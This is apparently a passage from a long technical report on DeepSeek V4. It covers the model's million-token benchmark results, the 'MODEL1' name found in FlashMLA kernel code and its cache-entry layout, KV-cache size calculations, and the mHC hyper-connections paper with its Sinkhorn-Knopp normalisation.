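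Even so, people who run V4 themselves don't always offer the full context window. vLLM's recipe for DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813, the official version from August, sets the limit at 800,000 tokens.

### Finding things in a long text

DeepSeek began pre-training V4 with passages of 4,000 tokens and increased the length to 16,000, then 64,000 and finally one million. It also looked for long documents to train on, particularly scientific papers and technical reports. This training doesn't guarantee that the model uses a long prompt well, so DeepSeek ran two tests at a million tokens.

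The first, OpenAI's MRCR, tests retrieval. The model reads a very long conversation in which a user makes many requests, some of them nearly identical. For example, eight requests for a short story about a lighthouse might be scattered among hundreds of others. At the end, the model has to reproduce the third lighthouse story, and the score measures how closely its answer matches the original. The model has to keep the eight stories apart and in order, so searching for the word "lighthouse" is not enough. A programmer faces a similar problem when a project has eight functions called "validate" and only the one in the billing module has a fault.

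The second test, CorpusQA, consists of questions about a large collection of documents, and DeepSeek considers it closer to real use. The company ran Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on both tests itself so that all the models had the same settings. It left out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI's service failed to answer many of the requests.

| Test at one million tokens | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
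|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR | 78.7 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 76.3 |
| CorpusQA (% correct) | 60.5 | 62.0 | 71.7 | 53.8 |

On both tests, V4-Pro scored more than nine points below Claude and more than seven above Gemini. V4-Flash also beat Gemini on both. It scored only 1.5 points below V4-Pro on CorpusQA, although it has less than a fifth as many parameters.

V4 needs its reasoning mode to do this well. With reasoning switched off, V4-Pro's score fell from 83.5 to 44.7 on MRCR and from 62.0 to 35.6 on CorpusQA. V4-Flash did even worse, getting only 15.5% of the CorpusQA questions right. Reasoning probably helps because the model can list the possible matches before it chooses one. On MRCR, V4-Pro scored 83.3 at the middle setting, nearly as high as at the top one, so most of the benefit comes from turning reasoning on rather than from reasoning for longer.

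The model's reasoning also takes up space in the context window. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4* notes that the highest reasoning setting requires a window of at least 384,000 tokens. A developer who fills almost all of the million tokens with code leaves very little room for reasoning.

V4 also becomes less reliable as the text gets longer. DeepSeek described the model's retrieval as very stable up to 128,000 tokens, with a visible decline after that. The same Hugging Face article gives values read from DeepSeek's graph for the version of MRCR with eight similar requests, which is scored from 0 to 1. V4-Pro scored above 0.82 for texts of up to 256,000 tokens, but only 0.59 at one million.

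That is far below the 83.5 in the table. The two figures would be consistent if 83.5 were an average over texts of many lengths up to a million tokens, since good results on the shorter texts would raise it. If so, the table greatly overstates V4's performance near the limit of its context window, and perhaps its rivals' too. For someone with a very long prompt, 0.59 is the more useful number. A developer who can cut a prompt from a million tokens to 250,000 by leaving out irrelevant files should probably do so, even though V4 would accept the full prompt.

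V3.2 can't process either test at full length, so these results don't show how much DeepSeek's models improved. LongBench-V2, a set of questions about long documents, gives a better comparison. DeepSeek ran it with the same settings on each base model, before post-training. V3.2's base model scored 40.2, V4-Flash's 44.7 and V4-Pro's 51.5. V4-Flash outscored V3.2 with about a third as many active parameters, so model size can't explain its improvement. But DeepSeek changed both the training data and the attention mechanism, and the scores don't show how much each contributed.

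### Long prompts made of code

None of these results is about code alone. Some LongBench-V2 questions concern code repositories, but DeepSeek published only an overall score. MRCR uses conversations and CorpusQA uses documents.

Code could be harder than prose for V4's kind of attention, which merges tokens and so discards detail. A slightly vague summary of a report can still be useful, but a program fails if one character in a variable name is wrong. But code also repeats its names exactly, which might make it easier for an indexer to match a function with the places that call it.

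Work on other models suggests that reading only part of a codebase can lower one model's accuracy and raise another's. Ho and colleagues asked two models to state which sections of a long text they needed, then hid the rest for part of each answer. On questions about code repositories, which averaged about 103,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 74.1% to 68.5% for Google's Gemma-4-31B but rose from 63.0% to 81.5% for Alibaba's Qwen-3.6-27B. V4 uses a different method and learned to select entries during training, while these models had no practice. Still, the results are a good reason to test V4 on code directly rather than assume that its scores on documents carry over.

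The software repair tests come closer to testing this claim. DeepSeek set a limit of 512,000 tokens for them, four times V3.2's whole window, but the scores don't show how many tasks came near it. The model also searches for files and opens a few as it goes, rather than receiving the whole project in one prompt, so it can succeed without holding most of the code in its window.

This is how many programmers now use these models, and it produces long texts in a different way. Each file the model opens and each error message it receives stays in the text, which may reach hundreds of thousands of tokens after several hundred steps. DeepSeek changed V4 to make use of the extra room. V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so it had to work out again what it had been doing. V4 keeps all of its reasoning as long as a job involves tools. If it has ruled out the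 database as the cause of a fault, its reasoning is still in the text when the user asks a follow-up question an hour later.

A higher token limit does seem to help with long tasks. While training V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek found that raising the limit to one million tokens continued to improve results on Terminal-Bench 3.0, its example of extremely long tasks. V4 itself did poorly on that benchmark. In September, DeepSeek reported a score of 11.8%, apparently for the August version of V4-Pro, compared with 30.0% for V4.1-Flash and 43.3% for Claude Opus 5. All three models can work with very long texts, so the gap must come more from planning, coding skill or tool use than from window size.

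### How the January claim holds up

The sources were right about long prompts in general. V4's context window is about eight times as large as V3.2's, and V4-Pro still retrieves well from a text of 256,000 tokens, twice V3.2's limit. Its accuracy is clearly worse at a million tokens, but it still scores 0.59 on a test with eight near-identical targets. V4 also scored higher than V3.2 on the same test, LongBench-V2.

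The claim about long coding prompts is probably true but has less support. V4 can hold far more code than V3.2 could, and the same attention layers process code and prose, so it would be surprising if none of the improvement carried over. But no published test gives both models a large codebase and asks questions whose answers depend on distant files, like the two conflicting lines in the payment example. The Information's sources may have seen results from such a test inside DeepSeek.

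This claim was also less likely to go out of date before the release than the one about beating Claude and GPT. Further training can change a model's coding scores a lot in a few months, but a company can't easily replace the attention mechanism in a finished model. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with ordinary attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion tokens, introduced sparse attention when it moved to passages of 64,000 tokens, and kept it from then on. It trained V4-Pro the same way, but with a longer first stage. Any version good enough to test against Claude in January almost certainly had CSA and HCA already, although DeepSeek may not yet have extended that version to a million tokens.

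Reuters' word "breakthroughs" fits V4's reduced memory use on long prompts better than its accuracy on them. Cutting the cache to a tenth of its former size is a large step for one generation of models, and because the weights are open, other companies can use the same design. On accuracy, V4 was still catching up, since Claude Opus 4.6 did better on both of DeepSeek's million-token tests. Those results also count against the retelling that merged the two January claims into one about V4 beating Claude and GPT at coding with long prompts. They don't disprove it, because Opus 4.6 came out after the report and neither test uses code.

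## The name MODEL1 in DeepSeek's public code

On 20 January 2026, the first anniversary of R1's release, developers noticed an unfamiliar model name, "MODEL1", in DeepSeek's public code. The name appeared in an update to FlashMLA, DeepSeek's library of attention routines on GitHub, next to "V32", the label for V3.2. TechNode reported the find the next day as a sign that DeepSeek was preparing a new flagship model.

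*DeepSeek reveals MODEL1 architecture in GitHub update ahead of V4* (Gülen, 2026) reported that the name appeared 28 times across 114 files. Since 28 mentions can appear in at most 28 files, 114 is probably the total number of files in the library or in the update.

This clue came from DeepSeek itself, and anyone could check it. But the company did not comment on MODEL1 at the time and does not appear to have explained the name since.

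### What FlashMLA does

FlashMLA's kernels, which are routines that run on graphics chips, carry out the attention step for DeepSeek's models. The chips read the KV cache in every layer for each new token, so a slow kernel slows the whole service.

Programmers make kernels fast by writing them for one exact data layout. Each entry in V3.2's cache takes up 656 bytes. If a new model's entries were 584 bytes long, V3.2's kernel would start reading the second entry 72 bytes too late and the third 144 bytes too late, and the results would be meaningless. FlashMLA therefore checks the sizes first and stops with an error if they are wrong. When DeepSeek changes the shape of its models' attention, it has to write new kernels before it can serve millions of users at a reasonable speed, although slower general-purpose code is enough for experiments.

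DeepSeek has a reason to publish its fast kernels, because people who download the open weights need them too. According to the documentation for DeepSeek's *FlashMLA* library, the company released its sparse attention kernels on 29 September 2025, together with the model that used them. V4 came out 94 days after the find, although this precedent might have led a reader to expect MODEL1 within days. The mid-February launch date came from The Information's report. Gülen's article said that the discovery suggested it, but the code contained no date.

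### A smaller cache entry

The clearest difference was in the head dimension, which is 576 in V3.2 and 512 in MODEL1. Each attention layer has many heads, which compare the same cache entries with different queries, and the head dimension is how many numbers each query and key contains. In V3.2, 512 of these numbers carry no information about a token's position, and the model rotates the other 64 to mark it.

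V4 has the same dimension. vLLM's code for serving V4 supports only 512, made up of 448 numbers that don't encode position and 64 that do. Data Party THU suggested in *What DeepSeek's Secret "Model1" Reveals About the Upcoming V4 LLM* that DeepSeek chose 512 to suit Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is plausible, since chips process data in blocks whose sizes are usually powers of two, but the code contains no explanation for the choice.

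The entries also became smaller. PaperAgent, in *Inside DeepSeek’s FlashMLA Update*, gave 576 bytes for MODEL1 and 656 for V3.2. The full layouts are:

| Part of one cache entry | V3.2 | MODEL1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers without position | 512 × 1 byte = 512 | 448 × 1 byte = 448 |
| Numbers with position | 64 × 2 bytes = 128 | 64 × 2 bytes = 128 |
| Scales | 4 × 4 bytes = 16 | 7 × 1 byte = 7 |
| Padding | None | 1 |
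| Total | 656 bytes | 584 bytes |

Most of the numbers are stored in FP8, which has only eight bits per number and so a narrow range. To fit larger numbers into it, the software divides a group of them by a shared scale and multiplies by that scale when it reads them back. Suppose the largest number in a group is 1,000 and the scale is 4. The result is 250, which the software stores as 256, the nearest number FP8 can represent, and later reads back as 1,024. DeepSeek keeps the 64 position numbers at 16 bits each because rounding errors do more harm there.

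V3.2 has one scale for every 128 numbers, while MODEL1 has one for every 64. Smaller groups help because one unusually large number makes the scale coarser for the rest of its group. MODEL1's scales can only be powers of two, so each fits in one byte instead of four, and the scales take less space overall even though there are more of them.

PaperAgent's figure of 576 bytes is the sum of the 448 and the 128, and omits the last eight bytes, which are for the scales. MODEL1's format stores the scales separately from the numbers, at the end of each block of entries, so they are easy to overlook. vLLM allocates 584 bytes to each of V4's entries, so PaperAgent's figure was only about 1% too low.

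The number 576 caused some confusion because it is also V3.2's head dimension. Data Party THU, a publishing platform of Tsinghua University's big data centre, used Google's Gemini model to read the code. Its article splits V3.2's 576 dimensions into 128 for position and 448 for everything else, but those are the byte counts from MODEL1's entry. The correct split for V3.2 is 64 for position and 512 for everything else.

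MODEL1 has a head dimension of 512 for both keys and values. PaperAgent also thought the update had fixed this size for the whole library, but the library still accepts V3.2's 576-number keys.

### The extra cache

PaperAgent noticed that the main attention function could now take a second cache, through arguments named "extra_k_cache" and "extra_indices_in_kvcache". The kernel attends to the entries in both caches. PaperAgent described this as a two-stage cache but did not say what it was for. The change it examined also removed "MODEL1-specific" from the function, so DeepSeek may have been removing a name it had not meant to publicise.

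The released model makes the purpose clear. When vLLM runs V4, it puts the window of recent tokens in the main cache and the merged entries in the extra one, and gives the kernel a list of merged entries to read. In a CSA layer, the indexer supplies this list. In an HCA layer, the list includes every merged entry available so far. The same sparse attention kernel can therefore serve both kinds of layer.

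For example, at token 1,000 an HCA layer has seven complete groups of 128 tokens, so its list has seven entries. A CSA layer has 250 groups of four, all of which fit within V4-Pro's limit of 1,024. Both layers also read the last 128 tokens from the main cache. Because the lists differ in length, the function takes another argument that specifies where the kernel should stop reading each one.

The second cache that developers saw in January was a trace of V4's most important change, the merging of tokens, but FlashMLA's code did not show the merging. FlashMLA reads entries from the cache after other code has merged the tokens, and an entry that stands for 128 tokens has the same 584-byte layout as an entry for one. Developers could tell that MODEL1 read from two places, but not that merging would let V4 handle a million tokens.

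Another argument, "attn_sink", matches V4 more exactly. FlashMLA first computes ordinary attention, in which the weights add up to one, and then multiplies the result by

exp(L) / ( exp(L) + exp(s) ), where exp(L) = Σₖ exp( z(k) )

Here *z(k)* is the strength of the match with entry *k*, and *s* is a learned number. An ordinary weight is exp(z(j)) / exp(L), so this factor changes the denominator from exp(L) to exp(L) + exp(s), as in V4's formula for attention weights. If the exponentials of the matches add up to 3 and exp(s) is 1, the weights total 0.75 instead of 1. PaperAgent's list of changes does not include this argument, so DeepSeek may have added it in a different update.

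### Features that V3.2 already had

Some features that developers linked to MODEL1 were not new. FlashMLA had supported sparse decoding with an FP8 cache since September, for V3.2-Exp. Decoding is the stage in which a model writes its answer token by token, after processing the prompt. FlashMLA's kernel read the selected cache entries in FP8 and converted them to a 16-bit format before doing the arithmetic. MODEL1 needed its own version because its entries and scales had a different layout.

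Support for Blackwell also predated MODEL1. Gülen called the chips "forthcoming", but FlashMLA's earlier documentation already listed a sparse decoding speed of 350 trillion operations a second on the B200, a Blackwell chip, and noted that DeepSeek had not really optimised decoding on that chip yet. The figure for the H800, a Hopper chip, was 410 trillion. Data Party THU presented the B200 speed and the version of Nvidia's software that the chip required as evidence about MODEL1. Both were in the documentation before MODEL1 appeared, so neither was evidence about a new model.

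These details also have little bearing on the reports that DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwell chips. Someone had run the kernels on a B200 by September, but DeepSeek could have rented one abroad or asked a partner to run the tests. DeepSeek also had reason to support Blackwell chips even if it owned none, because companies outside China serve its models on them.

The MODEL1 kernels complicate Reuters' report that DeepSeek withheld V4 from Nvidia before its release. If MODEL1 was V4, DeepSeek had published attention code for it, tuned for two generations of Nvidia's chips, about five weeks before the report. Nvidia's engineers could then have started studying an important part of the design in January. This is compatible with the report, because Nvidia still lacked the model itself and the rest of its code.

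### Position-aware values and Engram

Gülen also relayed a claim that MODEL1 had a feature called "Value Vector Position Awareness". The claim came from LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines. Data Party THU also listed the feature, and thought it was meant to stop information about position from fading in long texts.

In V3.2, the key consists of 512 numbers plus 64 position numbers, while the value consists of only the 512. In MODEL1, the key and value both have 512 numbers, so the value has to include the position numbers. A careful reader could have worked this out from the sizes alone, and V4 does work this way.

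But the explanation was wrong. Position gets into V4's values only as a side effect of using each entry as both key and value, and V4 corrects for it. *DeepSeek V4* does not list position-aware values among the model's main changes.

The guess about Engram had less evidence behind it. DeepSeek had published its paper on this lookup memory a week earlier, and Gülen wrote that the code might implement it. Data Party THU, which had picked up the name from online discussion, took Engram for a storage or cache compression technique. Engram retrieves stored vectors outside the attention step, so a library of attention kernels is unlikely to contain it. V4 does not use Engram, but DeepSeek added it in V4.1-Flash, which came out in September.

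According to TechNode, some developers also expected the new model to use mHC, DeepSeek's recently published method for connecting layers. They were right, but mHC also works outside the attention step, so FlashMLA contained no evidence for it. Both guesses linked the newest name in DeepSeek's code to the newest ideas in its papers, and only one was correct.

### Whether MODEL1 is V4

In January, the case that MODEL1 was V4 rested mostly on timing, since the unknown name appeared in DeepSeek's code less than two weeks after The Information's report on V4. Data Party THU's article adds an argument from Gemini that MODEL1 was probably the next main version, because it was a separate branch in the code alongside V32, not a modification of it.

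The new head dimension is a better reason to think MODEL1 was a new base model rather than another update of V3. V3.2-Exp kept V3's 576-number keys, which let DeepSeek start from V3.1-Terminus's parameters and train them further. Changing the size of the keys and values changes the shape of the learned matrices that produce them, so the old parameters no longer fit. DeepSeek would have had to convert them or train a new base model. MODEL1 could still have been R2, or an experiment that DeepSeek would later abandon.

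The released model greatly strengthens the case that MODEL1 is V4. FlashMLA's sparse decoding function identifies a model by its head dimension, treating 576 as V32 and 512 as MODEL1, and rejecting any other value. V4 has a head dimension of 512, so FlashMLA handles it as MODEL1 whenever vLLM uses this function for V4.

vLLM calls FlashMLA's kernel, which accepts only 584-byte entries from a model with this head dimension. vLLM therefore had to use that size, so the match is not independent evidence.

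The Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads' own version of the library supports the same conclusion. According to the error messages in *Source code for mate.flashmla*, the extra cache and the attn_sink argument work only for "sparse MODEL1 decode". An experimental MODEL1 routine for processing prompts also takes a compression ratio and a window length, which V4 needs and V3.2 does not.

DeepSeek has not confirmed any of this, so identifying MODEL1 with V4 remains an inference, though a very strong one. DeepSeek is very unlikely to have written the code for an unrelated model that happened to need the same entry size, two caches and the same unusual formula. The main doubt is what exactly the name referred to in January. V4-Pro and V4-Flash have the same kind of attention, so MODEL1 could have meant either, both, or an earlier prototype.

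### Working out the size of the cache

Because the layout of a cache entry is known, anyone can check DeepSeek's statement that V4-Pro's cache at a million tokens is 10% of the size V3.2's would be. A cache's size is the number of entries in each layer times the size of an entry times the number of layers.

V4-Pro's published configuration confirms the count of 30 CSA and 31 HCA layers. It also lists an extra module, left out of the calculation, that predicts further tokens.

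The CSA layers also store a small key for the indexer with each merged entry. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists these keys at 128 numbers each and the indexer's format as FP4, which uses four bits per number. Each key therefore takes 64 bytes, plus four for scales if every 32 numbers share a one-byte scale. V3.2's indexer keys also have 128 numbers, but in FP8, so each takes 132 bytes with a four-byte scale.

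For a text of 1,048,576 tokens, the totals are:

| | Entries per layer | Bytes per entry, with indexer key | Layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3.2 | 1,048,576 | 656 + 132 = 788 | 61 | 50.4 GB |
| V4-Pro, CSA | 262,144 | 584 + 68 = 652 | 30 | 5.13 GB |
| V4-Pro, HCA | 8,192 | 584 | 31 | 0.15 GB |
| V4-Pro, recent tokens | 128 | 584 | 61 | Under 0.01 GB |

V4-Pro's cache comes to 5.28 gigabytes, or 10.5% of V3.2's 50.4, which agrees with DeepSeek's rounded figure. Ignoring the space needed for the models, 80 gigabytes of memory could hold one V3.2 cache of this length or 15 V4-Pro caches.

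The cache size depends slightly on how a service stores the indexer keys. If it stored V4-Pro's in FP8 as well, the cache would grow to 5.78 gigabytes, or 11.5% of V3.2's. That is 8.7 times smaller, the same ratio vLLM's developers calculated.

The same method works for V4-Flash if its entries and indexer keys are the same size as V4-Pro's. Of its 43 layers, 41 store merged entries. If 21 of those are CSA layers, the cache takes about 3,500 bytes per token, or 7.3% of V3.2's. If 20 are, the share is 7.0%, and DeepSeek gives 7%. DeepSeek also puts V4.1-Flash's main cache at 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, which implies roughly 3,560 bytes for V4-Flash.

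Almost all of the saving comes from merging tokens. With V3.2's 656-byte entries and the same merging, V4-Pro's cache would still have been only 11.6% the size of V3.2's. The smaller entry that developers found in January lowered that figure by about one percentage point. Anyone predicting V4's memory use from the reported 576 and 656 bytes would have expected a saving of about 12%, but the actual saving was about 90%.

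## The mHC paper of January 2026

On 31 December 2025, DeepSeek published a paper about a new way of connecting a model's layers, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. Press coverage began on 2 January. Many people took the paper as a preview of the company's next model, and V4 does use mHC.

### Why people read the papers as previews

Part of the reason was the time of year. DeepSeek had released R1 shortly before the 2025 Lunar New Year, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *DeepSeek Signals Next AI Model Direction With New Training Research* reported speculation that it would do the same in 2026. The Star's *DeepSeek touts new training method as China pushes AI efficiency* (2026), a Bloomberg story, described the next flagship model as "widely dubbed the R2" and expected around the holiday. That story ran a week before The Information's report, so the February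 date was already circulating when The Information's sources gave it.

People also noticed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the last listed author. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, he uploaded the paper himself, as he had done with the V3 and R1 papers. But those two papers came out with their models, so neither was a preview. Liang's name is also weak evidence that a method will be in the next model, because he co-authored the January paper on Engram, which V4 does not use.

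DeepSeek's earlier design papers are better precedents. The company described its mixture-of-experts design in January 2024, four months before it released V2 with that design. In August 2024 its researchers published a method for spreading work evenly among the experts, four months before V3, which used it. V4 followed the mHC paper by 114 days, again just under four months. At least one earlier paper fits this pattern less closely. In February 2025, Liang and his colleagues published "native sparse attention", which, Ling reported in the South China Morning Post, sped up the processing of long texts by up to 11 times. The model DeepSeek released with sparse attention that September used a different method.

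In early January DeepSeek also released an expanded version of its paper on R1, a model that was then a year old, with training costs, failed experiments and a safety report. According to the South China Morning Post's story in The Star, the paper suggested that DeepSeek had kept all 18 of R1's core scientists and many of its 176 contributors. That was good news for DeepSeek's next models, but it gave no information about V4's design or release date.

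### Residual connections

A language model passes each token's vector through a long series of layers. In nearly all modern models, a layer does not replace the vector. It computes a correction and adds it:

x(l+1) = x(l) + F( x(l) )

Here *x(l)* is the vector that enters layer *l*, and *F* is the layer's own calculation, such as attention. Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia introduced this residual connection in 2015, in an image-recognition network called ResNet. After many layers, the vector is the original plus all the corrections:

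x(L) = x(l) + F( x(l) ) + F( x(l+1) ) + … + F( x(L−1) )

The first term makes deep networks trainable. During training, an error signal travels backwards through the network and determines how each parameter should change. Because *x(l)* appears in the sum unaltered, part of that signal reaches the early layers at full strength. Without the term, the signal would have to pass through every layer's calculation and could fade to almost nothing.

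### Hyper-connections

With an ordinary residual connection, everything the model has worked out about a token has to fit into one vector. In September 2024, researchers at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, proposed hyper-connections, which carry several such vectors, or streams, side by side. V4-Pro's vectors have 7,168 numbers, so four streams hold 28,672. Making the layers themselves four times as wide would be very expensive, but here each layer still reads and writes a single vector of the usual size. The update is

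X(l+1) = B X(l) + C F( A X(l) )

Each row of *X* holds one stream. With four streams, *A* is four weights that blend them into one input for the layer. *C* is four weights that set how much of the layer's output goes into each stream. *B* is a four-by-four matrix that mixes the old streams with one another. The model computes all 24 weights anew for every token, from the token's current streams and some learned constants.

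Most of the benefit comes from *B*. In a preliminary experiment in *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), mixing the streams with *B* lowered the training loss by 0.022, while using all three sets of weights lowered it by 0.027.

*B* is also the source of the trouble. By the time a token reaches layer *L*, the model has multiplied its old streams by a long chain of these matrices:

B(L−1) · … · B(l+1) · B(l)

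Nothing in the original method keeps this product near a safe size. Suppose there are only two streams, holding the numbers 10 and 2, and *B* at every layer is

| | From stream 1 | From stream 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To stream 1 | 3 | 1 |
| To stream 2 | 1 | 1 |

Ignoring what the layers add, the streams hold 32 and 12 after one layer and 368 and 152 after three. Much slower growth can also cause problems. A signal that grew by 14% at each step would be about 2,600 times as large after 60 steps, and one that shrank by 14% at each step would fall to about 0.01% of its original size. The error signal passes back through the same matrices, so it can explode or vanish too.

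Xie and colleagues saw this in a model with 27 billion parameters and 30 blocks. Each block has two mixing steps, for a total of 60. To measure the worst case, they multiplied the matrices together and took the largest row sum for signals going forward and the largest column sum for signals going back. The result should be about 1, but it peaked at around 3,000. The model's loss also jumped unexpectedly about 12,000 steps into a 50,000-step training run.

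### Keeping the streams stable

DeepSeek's remedy is to restrict *B* to averaging. Its entries must be zero or more, and each row and column must add up to 1. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic, and the "manifold" in mHC's name is the set of all such matrices.

Each row adds up to 1, so each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones and can't exceed the largest of them. Each column also adds up to 1, which keeps the total across the streams the same. The product of two doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so these limits hold however many layers the network has. With a single stream, *B* is the number 1, and the formula becomes an ordinary residual connection with weights on the layer's input and output.

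The model computes *B* by Sinkhorn-Knopp normalisation, a procedure from 1967. It starts with unrestricted numbers and takes the exponential of each, which makes them all positive. It then divides each column by its sum and each row by its sum. Dividing the rows changes the column sums a little, so it repeats both divisions.

Suppose the exponentials are the 3, 1, 1 and 1 from the example. The columns add up to 4 and 2, and dividing by those sums gives 0.75 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.25 and 0.5 in the bottom row. These rows add up to 1.25 and 0.75. Dividing each row by its sum completes the first round:

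| | Top row | Bottom row | Column sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 4, 2 |
| After round 1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.333, 0.667 | 0.933, 1.067 |
| After round 2 | 0.632, 0.368 | 0.364, 0.636 | 0.995, 1.005 |
| After round 3 | 0.634, 0.366 | 0.366, 0.634 | 1.000, 1.000 |

With the finished matrix, streams of 10 and 2 become 7.07 and 4.93 after one layer, and 6.08 and 5.92 after three. The total is 12 throughout.

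Repeated averaging has also made the streams nearly identical. Xie and colleagues regard the mixing as useful because it combines information from different streams. In a real network, each layer also adds its output to the streams in different proportions, and training can produce a *B* that mixes very little, so the streams need not end up the same.

DeepSeek also restricts the other weights, keeping those in *A* between 0 and 1 and those in *C* between 0 and 2. This stops positive and negative weights from cancelling each other out.

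### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues tested mHC on smaller models based on V3's design. They trained three versions of the 27-billion-parameter model on 262 billion tokens each, one with ordinary residual connections, one with unconstrained hyper-connections and one with mHC. Both kinds of hyper-connection had four streams, and mHC used 20 rounds of normalisation.

The mHC version trained smoothly and finished with a loss 0.021 lower than the ordinary version's. If DeepSeek measures loss in the usual way, the mHC version gave the correct next token about 2% more probability on average. The largest signal gain fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1.6. It stayed above 1 because 20 rounds of the procedure only approximate the constraint. The procedure ends with the rows, so the remaining error is in the columns, which affect the signals going backwards. An average error of less than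 1% per step can compound to a gain of 1.6 over 60 steps.

The scores on standard tests improved too:

| Test | Ordinary connections | Hyper-connections | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 43.8 | 48.9 | 51.0 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 47.0 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 46.7 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 22.0 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
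| TriviaQA (trivia) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 73.7 | 74.3 | 74.7 |

Across the eight tests, mHC scored an average of 4.5 points higher than ordinary connections, and unconstrained hyper-connections scored 3.6 points higher. So most of the improvement came from having several streams, and the constraint mainly made them safe to use. The table has one score per model and no margins of error, so the small gaps between the two kinds of hyper-connection may be chance. None of the tests involved writing code, so the paper provided no evidence for the rumours about V4's coding.

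To see whether the benefit would last in larger models, the researchers also trained models with 3 billion and 9 billion parameters. The advantage shrank only slightly between 3 billion and 27 billion. V4-Pro is about 59 times larger than the 27-billion-parameter model, so applying the result to it required a large extrapolation.

### The cost of four streams

Four streams need little extra arithmetic, but the chips have to move much more data to and from memory. For each token, an ordinary residual connection reads two vectors and writes one at every layer. Unconstrained hyper-connections with four streams read about 21 and write about 13. DeepSeek wrote kernels that combine several operations, so the chips load the streams fewer times.

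Training also has to keep intermediate results for the backward pass. DeepSeek saves only the streams that enter each block of layers and recomputes the rest when it needs them. Short blocks mean more saved streams, and long blocks mean more to hold at once while recomputing. For *n* streams and *L* layers, the block length that needs the least memory is about

√( nL / (n + 2) )

which is roughly six layers when *n* is 4 and *L* is 60. With these and other changes, four streams made training 6.7% slower.

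mHC makes each training step slower than an ordinary residual connection does. It can save computing only if the improved model reaches a given quality in fewer steps. The Bloomberg story in The Star, however, described mHC as reducing the computing and energy needed for training.

### What observers predicted

The clearest predictions appeared on 2 January in Business Insider's *China's DeepSeek kicked off 2026 with a new AI training method* (2026). Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, thought DeepSeek's record suggested that mHC would "definitely be implemented in their new model". Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research suggested only that mHC could form the backbone of V4, and thought there would most likely be no separate R2.

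Su and Sun were both right about mHC, and Sun was also right about R2. Sun's comment also put the name V4 in print a week before The Information used it. Robert Lea and Jasmine Lyu of Bloomberg Intelligence expected an R2 that could "upend the global AI sector again". Zhang Ruiwang, a systems architect in Beijing, told the South China Morning Post that the next model was unlikely to stun the world as R1 had.

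The contents of the mHC paper were a better clue to DeepSeek's plans than its timing or author list. Xie and colleagues mentioned "in-house large-scale training experiments" that supported their results, without giving the size of the models. They had also adapted DualPipe, the schedule DeepSeek uses to spread the training of very large models over many chips. That much engineering suggests the company planned to use the method.

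DeepSeek had almost certainly chosen mHC for V4 before it published the paper. Its staff had tested a version of V4 by 9 January, and the connections between layers are hard to change in a trained model, as is the attention mechanism.

### mHC in the released model

*DeepSeek V4* lists mHC first among the changes from V3's architecture. V4-Pro and V4-Flash both use four streams and 20 rounds of normalisation, as in the published experiments.

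DeepSeek again puts the extra time at 6.7%, but specifies that this is a share of one "overlapped 1F1B pipeline stage". In pipeline training, each group of chips holds a few of the model's layers and alternates between a forward pass for one batch of text and a backward pass for another. The figure applies to the part of training where those passes overlap, so the effect on total training time could be somewhat different. DeepSeek may have taken the December figure from V4's own training, or reused it.

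The four streams also complicate work with the finished model. LMSYS found that calculating the mixing weights can become a bottleneck when V4 serves only a few users at once, and wrote a faster kernel for it. For reinforcement learning on V4-Flash, LMSYS froze the Sinkhorn-Knopp step, which it counted among the model's unstable parts. DeepSeek also had instability, but it traced the jumps in V4's loss to the experts, which mHC does not control.

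How much mHC adds to V4's scores is unknown. To measure it, DeepSeek would have to train a second V4 without mHC. Its published comparison is between the base models of V3.2 and V4, which also differ in size, training data, attention and optimiser (the method that updates the parameters). Still, this comparison suggests that the gains mHC gave small models may not carry over to V4. BBH and DROP were two of the tests on which mHC helped the small models most, by about seven points each. V4-Pro's base model scored 87.5 on BBH, against 87.6 for V3.2's, and 88.7 on DROP, against 88.2. Those scores may be close to the highest these tests allow, which would hide an improvement.

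### Later tests of mHC

*mHC-lite* (2026), released by outside researchers in January, points out that a fixed number of normalisation rounds, such as the 20 in mHC, does not guarantee a doubly stochastic matrix, and that small errors can build up over many layers. The example above converged in three rounds because its numbers were similar. With 1,000 in place of the 3, the columns would still add up to 0.99 and 1.01 after 20 rounds.

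The problem is probably mild in V4. V4-Pro has 61 blocks, about twice as many as the 27-billion-parameter model. If its errors were the same size on average, a gain of 1.6 would grow to about 2.6, still far below 3,000. But DeepSeek has not published a measured gain for V4.

Several groups have proposed ways to meet the constraint exactly. Any doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the streams, so a model could learn those weights directly. But the number of permutations grows from 24 with four streams to 40,320 with eight, which would require far too many parameters. *KromHC* avoids this by building a large matrix out of several small ones.

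In May, *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training of deep neural networks* (2026) compared mHC's procedure with another way of enforcing the constraint, in an image classifier. The alternative needed less memory and was slightly but consistently more accurate, even when mHC used 30 rounds. The memory result may not apply to V4, because the Sinkhorn version in that test stored the results of every round for the backward pass, while DeepSeek's kernel recomputes them. The accuracy result comes from a much smaller model and a short training run.

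Other researchers have questioned the constraint itself. *oHC* (September 2026) replaces the averaging with rotations, which don't change the signal's length and, unlike averaging, don't make the streams more alike.

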